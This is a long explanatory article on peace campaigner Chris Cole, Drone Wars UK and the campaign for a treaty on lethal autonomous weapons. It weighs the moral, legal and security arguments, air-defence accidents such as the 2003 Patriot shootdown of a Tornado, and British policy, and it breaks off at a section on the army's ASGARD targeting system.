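# Chris Cole and Drone Wars UK on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons

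## Who Chris Cole is and what he wants banned

Chris Cole is a British peace campaigner who founded and directs Drone Wars UK, a small organisation that investigates armed drones and campaigns against their use. He also wants governments to agree an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Diplomats tend to call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the campaign against them uses the term "killer robots". States have discussed them at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing a treaty.

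Cole seldom calls for a ban alone. He signs letters with other groups, his colleague Peter Burt writes much of Drone Wars UK's detailed work on autonomy, and the treaty design comes from Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that Drone Wars UK belongs to. Cole, his organisation and the coalition do not want exactly the same things, so it matters which of them is making a particular demand.

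### Drone Wars UK and the campaign

Cole worked in the peace movement before he turned to drones. According to TruePublica's *Chris Cole* (2016), he had directed the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, and co-ordinated the Campaign Against Arms Trade, and he co-wrote *Convenient Killing*, a 2010 report on armed drones. Drone Wars UK began in spring 2010, according to Chris Jones of the civil liberties group Statewatch. Woods and Slater (2011), who interviewed Cole for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, called it a blog and credited it with uncovering details of the first civilian deaths from British drone strikes.

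The organisation is still tiny. Drone Wars UK's *The Drone Wars Team* lists Cole as the only full-time member of staff. Burt, who covers artificial intelligence and autonomy, and Eleanor Taylor, who handles communications and research, each work three days a week.

Drone Wars UK bases much of its work on freedom of information requests, which it uses to scrutinise British drone operations. It has taken the Ministry of Defence to court when the ministry refused to release information. It also maintains a public dataset on British use of armed drones, publishes reports and briefings, and supplies evidence to MPs. Cole himself has submitted evidence to parliamentary committees on defence, human rights and arms exports. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* illustrates what this work can and cannot achieve. Alongside a briefing on the software company Palantir, the organisation published a list of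 26 Ministry of Defence programmes that develop AI for warfighting, to its knowledge the first such list. The ministry would give no details of three Royal Air Force programmes on the list, and Drone Wars UK thinks other, classified programmes almost certainly exist.

Drone Wars UK calls itself a founder member of both Stop Killer Robots and its British wing, the UK Campaign, in *Drone Wars and 'Killer Robots'*. It takes an interest in autonomous weapons because it regards armed drones as a gateway to them. Non-governmental organisations formed the international coalition in October 2012 and launched it in 2013, and it now has more than 300 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Drone Wars UK is not one of the twelve groups on the steering committee that leads the coalition, so Cole's formal role is in the UK Campaign.

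He has sat there beside larger organisations. UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), written for a government review of foreign and defence policy, lists five groups on the British steering committee: Drone Wars UK, Amnesty International UK, the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF-UK), and Article 36, a specialist group on weapons law. It also notes that members may not endorse every point made on their behalf. UNA-UK explains that the UK Campaign writes to ministers and runs an informal group of parliamentarians from the four biggest British parties.

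### Where the human decision falls

Suppose an army wants to destroy the lorries that carry ammunition to an enemy's front line.

The crew of a remotely piloted drone watches a lorry on a video feed from far away, judges that it is a lawful target and fires. The aircraft may hold its height and follow its route by itself, but a person still chooses to attack that particular lorry at that moment.

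An AI targeting system sifts satellite images, drone footage and telephone data and puts the lorry on a list of suggested targets. An officer approves the suggestion, and a gun crew or a drone carries out the attack. The human decision is the approval, and its value depends on how much time the officer has and what the officer can check. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* gives Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven as examples. In Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Cole describes a British example, ASGARD, as an army network that uses AI to connect sensors with artillery, tanks and rockets so that commanders can find and strike targets faster.

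A commander using an autonomous weapon sets an area, a time limit and a target profile, such as the heat and outline of a heavy lorry, then releases the munition over a stretch of road. Forty minutes later a sensor finds a match and the munition dives without anyone having looked at that lorry. The last human decision was to activate the weapon, when nobody knew which vehicle it would hit or who would be standing next to it.

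Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* defines autonomous weapons by the interval between activation and attack, when sensor processing determines what is attacked, when and where. A crude heat sensor would be enough to meet this definition, which does not require intelligence. In *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Burt adopted a similar sensor-based approach from Article 36 on behalf of Drone Wars UK.

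The coalition does not count weapons as autonomous if they recognise targets by themselves but wait for an operator to approve each attack. Burt points out that a technical upgrade could remove the need for approval, making the same hardware autonomous without changing how it looks. Stop Killer Robots concedes that it is difficult to verify how much autonomy a system has over which function, which is a problem for any treaty that draws the line at operator approval.

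The proposed treaty would not cover AI targeting systems. The coalition has serious worries about them but classes them as data processing, not weapons. Cole's September 2026 post discusses at length the Digital Targeting Web, a £1.8 billion network of which ASGARD is the army's part, but the treaty he supports would not restrict the network's target recommendations as long as a person approves each attack.

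### The letter of December 2021

On 3 December 2021 Cole and four others wrote to Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, on behalf of the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The other signatories were Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK, Oliver Feeley-Sprague of Amnesty International UK, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 and Taniel Yusef of WILPF-UK. Because all five signed it, *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) is good evidence of the positions Cole has endorsed, but weaker evidence of how he would word them himself.

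It begins by asking Britain to support a "legally-binding instrument", diplomatic language for a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. A code of conduct or a political declaration would not qualify.

The instrument should then prohibit the development of weapons "capable of targeting humans autonomously". Banning development would stop the work before any army fielded such a weapon. The word "capable" is more troublesome because, read strictly, it would cover a weapon sold for use against vehicles if it could also target people. A sensor that detects the heat of an engine may well detect body heat too.

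Finally, the instrument should keep the use of force under meaningful human control. The letter calls for prohibitions combined with "positive obligations", so that people stay in effective control of every weapons system. These obligations are things a state must do, such as limiting how long and over what area a weapon operates. The letter does not define meaningful human control. As the campaign uses the term, a person must understand the system and the situation well enough to judge each use of force and answer for it. Burt's version requires a human who oversees the weapon, understands how it functions and is aware of the consequences of using it in that situation. A commander might meet that standard by releasing the lorry-hunting munition for ten minutes over a closed military road, knowing what its sensor tends to mistake for a lorry, but would not meet it by releasing the munition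 for two days over a city. On this reading, an officer who approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds without time to examine them would also fall short, even though a human is "in the loop".

The signatories base their case on human dignity, the danger to civilians and the difficulty of complying with the law of war. Britain had earlier said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, but by 2021 it was promising "context-appropriate human involvement". The signatories ask ministers to explain the change and to clarify whether a human will always be in the loop. They also ask for a commitment that the products of publicly funded research will never be used in lethal autonomous weapons.

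The letter's other request is about where to negotiate, and the two relevant UN forums have different rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, and its review conferences can tell that group to negotiate a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop them. The CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The General Assembly includes every UN member and votes by majority. A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the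 full Assembly; Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) describes an Austrian draft that passed the committee by 161 votes to 3. Such a resolution can request a report or set up talks, as the Austrian one did in New York, but it does not outlaw a weapon. The Assembly can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, which no state could veto but any state could decline to join.

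Cole and his co-signatories asked Britain to back a negotiating mandate in the CCW and, whatever happened there, to pursue a treaty with other states. In 2020 the UK Campaign had already cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which groups of states negotiated separately, as precedents for leaving the CCW. By July 2024 one signatory, Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, was urging ministers to support negotiations in the UN General Assembly. The CCW route has since become harder to defend. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that the CCW's November 2026 conference ended without a mandate for a treaty and put off the question until 2028. It did so despite growing support for a binding instrument, which the letter put at 69 states and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding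 instrument on autonomous weapons* put at 98 in November 2026.

### What "ban" means

When Cole welcomed the first General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, he told Computer Weekly that it was an important step in "the campaign to ban Killer Robots". The letter follows the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, rather than seeking to end all autonomy in weapons.

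The coalition's current policy would ban two groups of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, for instance because a user cannot limit where or how long they operate, or because the type of target could change during a mission without human approval. The second is weapons that target people, even with a human in control. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, subject to rules on their design and use. Burt, for example, would ban sentry robots that fire on people and systems that build their target profiles through machine learning, and would regulate automated air defences.

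Stop Killer Robots says it wants this mixture of prohibitions and positive obligations "rather than a full 'ban'", because it would cover more weapons than prohibition alone. It also reserves the name "killer robots" for the prohibited tier, and Cole's phrase is accurate in that sense. That usage took time to settle. Fortune, in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, reported from the London launch in 2013 that the members' common goal was to pre-emptively prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The mixture goes back to a November 2019 paper, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020).

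The letter is looser than the current policy in several places. The only prohibition it names is on targeting people, and it covers uncontrollable weapons only under the general word "prohibitions". The UK Campaign had spelled out both in 2020, so this looks like abbreviation rather than disagreement. The letter objects to weapons "capable of" targeting humans, while the policy objects to those that would target them, which is narrower and probably easier to apply. The letter also calls for safeguarding control of "all weapons systems", while the policy covers only weapons that sensors can trigger. Taken literally, the letter's treaty would extend to remotely piloted drones and ordinary rifles. This is more likely careless drafting than a separate demand, since the 2020 proposal also covered only sensor-based weapons.

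Under the two-tier design, the rule against targeting people depends on what the sensor is meant to detect, so a munition that targets tanks could be regulated rather than banned even though it kills their crews. Burt told the Lords that it could never be ethically acceptable to allow a machine to take a human life, but the treaty he recommends in the same document seems to allow this in some cases.

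### What Cole opposes beyond the treaty

Cole sees autonomous weapons as part of a larger problem. He told VICE that his main objection to armed drones is that they make war more likely, because leaders who don't risk their own troops' deaths can more easily choose force over slow diplomacy. This objection applies just as much to drones with human pilots. Drone Wars UK's *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims* sets out a strategy to reduce the harm from armed drones and eventually end their use, though the organisation admits elsewhere that an international ban is some distance away.

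He also opposes higher military spending. In March 2025 Cole (2025), in *Companies vying for share of purloined aid budget*, attacked the government for cutting overseas aid to pay for weapons technology. His September 2026 post on the Drone Wars UK site calls the sums in the latest defence plan "eye-watering": £298 billion over four years, including £5 billion for drones and more than £5 billion for military AI. (Cole describes a rise from £54 billion a year in 2024 to £80 billion in 2029 as 27 per cent; those figures give 48.)

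None of this is in the 2021 letter, and his partners in the UK Campaign need not agree with it. Their joint documents take a different tone. The 2020 submission argues that a treaty would protect British soldiers and help the country lead in ethical AI, and the letter closes by acknowledging "significant overlaps" between the campaign's objectives and the government's. A state could join the treaty and still keep all its remotely piloted drones and keep raising its defence budget.

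## The moral, legal and security arguments for a ban

Cole and his allies make several independent arguments for a treaty. The letter he signed in December 2021 contains the moral argument and most of the legal one. The security arguments come mainly from Drone Wars UK. They fit the proposed treaty less well because the group developed them against remotely piloted drones before applying them to autonomous weapons.

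### Dignity

In its letter, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argues on moral grounds that a machine that senses a person and then kills them treats that person as an object. Nobody should treat human beings that way, even in war, so the signatories conclude that machines should never select people as targets. They make no exception for machines that do it accurately. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that such a weapon would represent people by data like weight, heat or sound, and could also discriminate if its makers built age, gender or race into the profile it uses to select targets.

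One objection to the dignity argument is that a human decision does not make death in war dignified. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away never sees the men he kills, and soldiers who do see their victims have sometimes tortured them before killing them. If dignity requires the killer to recognise the victim as a person, artillery violates it too. Defenders can reply that the gunner, or whoever gave him the target, could have held fire and must answer for not doing so. On this view, killing by an autonomous weapon is wrong because no person judges whether to kill, however the victim dies.

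That is a better argument, but it is no longer really about the victim's dignity, and it separates the two cases less clearly than the signatories suggest. A commander who releases a munition over a road has also made a judgement, only earlier and with less information. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's willingness to leave munitions that seek out crewed tanks legal.

If an autonomous weapon would kill half as many civilians as infantry fighting in the same street, a ban on principle would lead to more civilian deaths. Campaigners can accept those deaths, or they can deny that the weapons will ever be that much safer for civilians, which moves them from the moral argument to the legal one.

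### The law of war

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would do civilians excessive harm for the military advantage expected, and to take precautions. The letter's signatories say nobody could ensure that a weapon targeting people autonomously would meet the first duty. According to UNA-UK's account of a 2025 Westminster roundtable, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School argued that machines lack the judgement all three duties require. She said weapons outside meaningful human control therefore cannot meet existing standards, and Britain should support a treaty.

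To comply with the rule of distinction, a weapon would have to interpret behaviour as well as recognise uniforms, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and withdraws protection from civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether software can do this is an empirical question, and the answer may change. Drone Wars UK's *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, a briefing of May 2025, supports its doubts about military AI by pointing out that chatbots make serious mistakes. That was weak evidence at the time, and it is a poor basis for a permanent ban. Proportionality gives the campaign a stronger argument, because it requires a judgement about how many civilian deaths a target such as a bridge would justify, which no sensor measures.

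Major Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army officer then at the think tank Chatham House, accepted that last point in 2018 but drew the opposite conclusion. In the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*, she argued that a machine has no moral agency and so cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In her view, humanitarian law therefore already rules out handing such decisions to unpredictable systems, and a new ban would add little. She thought a ban might also do harm, since well-designed automation under effective human control can help armies obey the law. British ministers have also held that existing law is enough. UNA-UK quotes Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, calling compliance with it "absolutely essential".

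McKendrick's argument is strongest against a machine that its users expect to make legal judgements, but the weapons in the campaign's definition need not make any. The commander makes them in advance, for a stretch of road and a period of time. Existing law does not limit how large an area or how many hours one judgement may cover, but a treaty could. Human Rights Watch adds that explicit prohibitions are easier to monitor and can stigmatise a weapon even among states that never join. And if the law already forbids uncontrollable weapons, a state that obeys it gives up little by signing. These points make a good case for new rules but a weaker one for prohibition, except where a weapon is too unpredictable for any advance judgement to be worth much.

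Responsibility is a separate problem, which the May 2025 briefing lists among the "largely unresolved" questions about autonomy and the letter leaves out. The law deters unlawful killing by holding people responsible for it, so the deterrent fails if nobody is held responsible. If a munition selects a school bus as its target, the commander can say that nobody chose the bus, and the programmer can say that the software met its specification.

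States agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using these systems, as Alexander Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. But war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander who acts in good faith and is surprised by what a weapon does has neither. The same is true of an officer whose guided missile veers off course because of a faulty fin, and nobody proposes to ban guided missiles for that reason. There is a gap in accountability, but it is probably narrower than campaigners imply, and it widens as the weapon's behaviour becomes harder to foresee.

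### Whether remote weapons make war easier

Drone Wars UK's oldest security argument is that armed drones make war more likely, an objection Cole raised with VICE. Voters dislike seeing soldiers come home in coffins, and unmanned weapons remove that political deterrent. Drone Wars UK (2014) described television pictures of grieving families as a definite restraint on politicians. In *UK government accused of ‘normalising’ killing people by drone* (Elmaazi 2020), Cole said that drones let states fight "with virtual impunity" and shift the burden of war from soldiers to civilians. The 2014 and 2020 statements were about remotely piloted aircraft. The May 2025 briefing extends the argument to autonomous systems, and to armed groups as well as governments.

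The Ministry of Defence has conceded part of this argument. In February 2016 Cole quoted its paper on future warfare, which says that fewer casualties might lower political risk and so change the threshold for using force. The quotation opens an article that also ran as TruePublica's *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds* (2016). The article is mainly about an experiment by the political scientists Walsh and Schulzke (2015) in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, which the US Army War College funded and published.

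They recruited 3,784 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each one a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose (fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, or saving a government from violent overthrow). That made twelve versions, each read by roughly 300 people. The drone stories said no American personnel would be at risk. The aircraft stories said the target probably had no weapons able to reach the planes, and the ground troop stories did not mention danger. Readers then estimated American casualties and rated the attack on a four-step scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

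Readers expected the fewest casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than piloted air strikes for three. They preferred piloted aircraft for stopping mass killings, and Walsh and Schulzke could not explain why. The differences were small. Average support fell from just below "somewhat approve" towards "somewhat disapprove" as the means became riskier. Reading about a drone strike instead of a ground attack changed support by about as much as the difference between men's and women's support. The researchers concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

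Cole called the study important and reported that the researchers thought critics overstated the effect. He was less careful with one quotation, ending it just before the words that make an exception for humanitarian interventions. He also objected that the experiment had no scenario without military force. He was only partly right, because participants could disapprove of the attack they read about, although none of them read about a diplomatic alternative. His better point was that approval ratings don't address the central question of whether leaders with drones attack where they would otherwise have done nothing. He asked whether the United States would have struck Pakistan so often without drones. A survey of the public cannot answer that. This survey also cannot fully isolate the fear of casualties, because a ground operation differs from a drone strike in scale and length as well as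 in danger.

A bigger problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons is that Walsh and Schulzke tested only remotely piloted drones and expected autonomous ones to have no further effect by reducing casualties, because a pilot far from the battlefield is already safe. If they are right, the threshold argument supports Cole's wider opposition to armed drones but gives no reason to treat autonomous weapons differently.

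The argument could be based on scale instead. Blanchard notes that autonomous weapons could make up for shortages of personnel, keep working without a communication link and, if cheap, be expendable. An army that doesn't need a crew or a radio link for each aircraft can attack in more places at once, which may tempt leaders who would not be tempted by their pilots' safety alone. This is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence about it.

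### Spread and inevitability

The May 2025 briefing claims that just over a decade earlier only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, and that many states and armed groups now use them, with heavy civilian casualties. It argues that whatever Britain pays to develop will spread in the same way and may be used against Britain, so the government should work on international controls rather than fund lethal autonomous drones.

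The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Turkey developed and exported the Bayraktar TB2, one of the drones the briefing discusses, and British restraint would not have kept it off the market. British ministers can point to the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, which warned that competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. If others will build the weapons regardless, holding back seems to put Britain at a disadvantage for no benefit. Drone Wars UK replies that this is a reason for rules that bind everyone. That is fair, but the argument then depends on whether such rules can work.

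In a briefing, Drone Wars UK argues that states could prevent the development of lethal autonomous weapons through treaties and norms, confidence-building measures and limits they impose on themselves. Others think the technology is coming whatever governments agree. The same briefing calls the spread of new drone technology inevitable, which is in some tension with its argument for prevention. The two claims are consistent only if governments act before a weapon exists, which is why the campaign wants to prohibit development as well as use.

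The briefing also does not address the strongest pressure towards autonomy. It cites the thousands of drones that Ukraine and Russia lose to electronic jamming and other countermeasures as evidence that drones are overrated. But an army can see losses to jamming as a reason to adopt autonomous weapons, because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, and a weapon that finds its own target does not need that link.

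### What earlier treaties achieved

Cole and his co-signatories wrote that past disarmament treaties had prevented widespread proliferation and reduced risks to soldiers as well as civilians, but they named no treaty. Of the several that Human Rights Watch cites, the closest in timing is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it. The protocol still let surgeons use lasers and armed forces use them against equipment. But Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were a much narrower class of weapon, and armies had little need of them. It is probably too late to act as early on autonomous weapons, which Blanchard writes already cause daily casualties in Ukraine.

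The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is closer in substance to a ban on autonomous weapons. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. A mine's legality thus depends on whether a person decides to detonate it. More than 160 states joined the treaty, and members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

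Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which all five border. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

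Most members have stayed, so the letter's claim is still partly right. The treaties cut stocks and made the weapons disreputable in much of the world, but they held least well where a member faced an armed neighbour that had never joined. That is a problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because armies value these weapons more than mines and several of the strongest military powers may well refuse to give them up. Leaving could also be quicker, because a country that has kept its AI-equipped drones under human approval might need only a software update, while one that has destroyed its mines must buy or build new ones.

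### Blanchard's middle course

Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that a "ban or bust" mentality had stalled the diplomacy. He objects that governments talk as if the only choice were whether to negotiate a treaty, though he does not argue against one. But he and a colleague found that policymakers were weighing many options. The policymakers differed over how restrictive the rules should be, whether the rules should address human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and what form they should take, from binding law through political declarations to continued dialogue. Some fear that a modest agreement would end the chance of a serious one. Others think guidance on how existing law applies can change behaviour now and become law later.

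He admits that openness about these differences could reveal either more agreement than states realise or too many disagreements to settle. His criticism also applies only partly to the campaign. The two-tier design that Cole supports is already a compromise on content, with most of its detail in the regulations. The 2021 letter does not compromise on form, though, since it calls for a binding instrument. Campaigners can fairly say that governments have tried small steps for more than ten years and have little beyond the 2019 principles to show for it. Blanchard's incrementalists would reply that a declaration signed by major military powers may restrain more weapons than a treaty they ignore. The landmine record lends some support to that reply, though a declaration is even easier to abandon than a treaty.

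### Public opinion

Polls mostly favour the campaign, by margins that depend on the question. Morning Consult ran Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) on 6–8 March 2026 with 2,200 American adults. Some 57 per cent disagreed that AI weapons should ever be free to "decide on their own when to take a human life in war", with no person having the last word, while 29 per cent agreed and 14 per cent were unsure. On a weaker statement, that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, 75 per cent agreed. The sponsor campaigns for AI safeguards, and neither question mentions a treaty or what rival countries might do.

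Americans are more likely to support developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons if other countries develop them first. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup survey in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing the weapons and 39 per cent were in favour. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent opposed.

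Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), conducted for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries, including about 1,000 in Britain. Ipsos asked how they felt about the use in war of weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Across all countries, 61 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in support; in Britain, according to Stop Killer Robots, 56 per cent were opposed. Two-thirds of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while only 24 per cent said that the weapons would be illegal, so the dignity argument seems to persuade far more people than the legal one.

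A 2019 YouGov poll for the campaign asked whether the respondent's country should "work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Human Rights Watch, *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban*, 2019). Stop Killer Robots reported the result in *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots*, but Britain was not among the ten countries polled. Allison's *Polling shows Britons feel less safe than five years ago* reports that in a November 2025 poll of 2,052 British adults, more than half of every age group supported investing in AI and autonomous systems. People can support that investment and still want a human to decide whom the systems kill.

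## What existing weapons and British programmes show about human control

Much of the case for a treaty depends on how much control a person has when approving a target that a machine has found. Air defence systems provide the longest record of this, because navies and armies have had versions that can fire automatically since around 1980. Drone Wars UK helped publish a study of these systems' failures and also monitors the Ministry of Defence's AI programmes. The evidence on air defence is firmer because official inquiries examined several of the accidents, while much about the ministry's current programmes is secret.

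### Air defence systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examined 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Bode and Watts are academics, but their report is not independent of the campaign. The University of Southern Denmark's Centre for War Studies published it with Drone Wars UK, and Cole and Burt commented on drafts.

An air defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires guns or missiles at those that look hostile. In manual mode an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode the system fires at anything that meets its programmed criteria unless the operator stops it. The operator may have little time to do so. The Russian Tor-M1 can reportedly launch a missile as little as eight seconds after identifying a target. Bode and Watts argue that decades of upgrades have turned operators from controllers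 into supervisors, and that armed forces have come to treat this as normal without openly debating it.

They chose systems to cover short-range, area and ballistic missile defence and the main countries developing autonomous weapons. They deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners, so their cases show how human control can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does. For technical details they relied on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing. They warn that an army may own a system with an automatic mode without using that mode.

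The failures don't all point the same way. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after disregarding instruments that were tracking it correctly. In 2020 an Iranian crew destroyed a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because its software would not have classified an airliner that way. (They could not establish the mode of the Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.)

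Bode and Watts argue that blaming human error ignores the conditions in which armies expect operators to decide. The Iranian operator, they say, had about ten seconds, no full picture of the air traffic and no working link to a superior. This is their reply to anyone who might cite the American and Iranian cases as reasons to trust the machine more.

### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. On the ground below, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next.

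The pilot began his descent. At just under 18,000 feet, the aircraft's flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them.

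The battery sent out an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded that code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was working alone.)

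The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died instantly. If the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew approved this launch and followed their rules of engagement, but they had no independent way to check what the screen showed. The query added little, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for recognising a hostile missile. The crew did not know how loose those criteria were, and they could not see who else was flying. They understood neither the system nor the situation well enough to meet the campaign's standard of meaningful human control.

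The American inquiry, by contrast, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, and several of them, such as the route that planners gave returning aircraft, had little to do with automation. Bode and Watts focus on the relation between crew and machine, which suits their purpose but makes the accident look simpler than it was. They also write that the Patriot's algorithm "was trained on a data set". The ministry instead describes programmed criteria, so the shootdown provides no evidence about machine learning, though it is good evidence about hurried approval.

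Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F-18 and killed its pilot. Two of the system's eleven engagements in the invasion had hit friendly aircraft. The US Army then required Patriot crews to get permission from an air force authority before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the army, thought this took the system "out of the fight", since ballistic missiles arrive too fast for such a check. Any rule that gives operators more time makes a weapon less effective in this way, and the loss is greatest in air defence.

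Bode and Watts nevertheless want a treaty to require that whoever supervises a weapon understands how it picks targets and where it is weak, has an adequate view of the situation, and can question its choices. That is stricter than the coalition's position in 2020, when it accepted that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun seemed to operate within meaningful human control. Persuading states to agree would also be hard, because at least 89 armed forces have air defence systems, and many of those systems might not meet the requirements in automatic mode.

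### The Lords inquiry

Before the air defence study, Burt's 2018 report for Drone Wars UK, *Off the Leash*, had called armed drones a "halfway house" to fully autonomous weapons. In evidence to the House of Lords in April 2023, he used the air defence accidents to argue that the slide towards such weapons had already begun. He blamed the accidents on the systems' speed, the complexity of their tasks and the demands they make on operators.

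Burt answered ministers who think existing law is enough by arguing that powerful states stretch it. He quoted Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, who said that international law "progresses through violations". A treaty would define the use of weapons outside human control as a war crime, so stretching the rules would carry more serious consequences. Burt also proposed domestic measures that go well beyond the coalition's programme: an AI act with no military exemption, an independent regulator covering the armed forces, tighter export controls, and a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists.

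Burt's point about upgrades has held up better than his claim to the committee that AI was too fragile and error-prone for driverless cars, let alone for weapons. When he said this, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. His point about upgrades applies even if AI is reliable. If a weapon needs human approval only because its software requires it, better software makes removing that step more tempting.

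In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and lead international efforts to regulate such weapons. The peers agreed with Burt about the problem but only partly supported his solution, since they left open whether the result should be a treaty or something non-binding. The government declined to adopt a definition in its reply of February 2024.

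### What British ministers have promised

The lack of a definition matters because every British assurance depends on one. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that in British operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. He added that a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles, found their own targets, but that a human still had to authorise release. Bode and Watts, who quote the answer, note that Phalanx can also fire in automatic mode. His statement is true only if British forces never use that mode, or if switching it on counts as authorisation.

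The ministry also defined autonomy unusually strictly. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told the Lords inquiry that under the British definition an autonomous system had to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". He thought this would cover only some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. The ministry's assurance that it did "not plan to develop" lethal autonomous weapons therefore ruled out very little. It did not apply, for example, to a munition that seeks out lorries by their heat, because such a munition cannot understand intent.

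Current policy keeps a version of that assurance and pairs it with "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that Cole and his co-signatories asked ministers to explain in 2021. Drone Wars UK calls the phrase so vague as to be meaningless. The level of involvement may reasonably vary, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and officers planning to destroy a bridge may have days, but the phrase sets no minimum for either case and does not say who judges the context. Lord Astor's statement could at least be tested, because a single launch without authorisation would have proved it false.

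### ASGARD, from sensor to strike

The British Army tried out its AI targeting system, ASGARD, in a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. Drone Wars UK pieced together how it worked from press reports of the exercise and of a ministry briefing that July.

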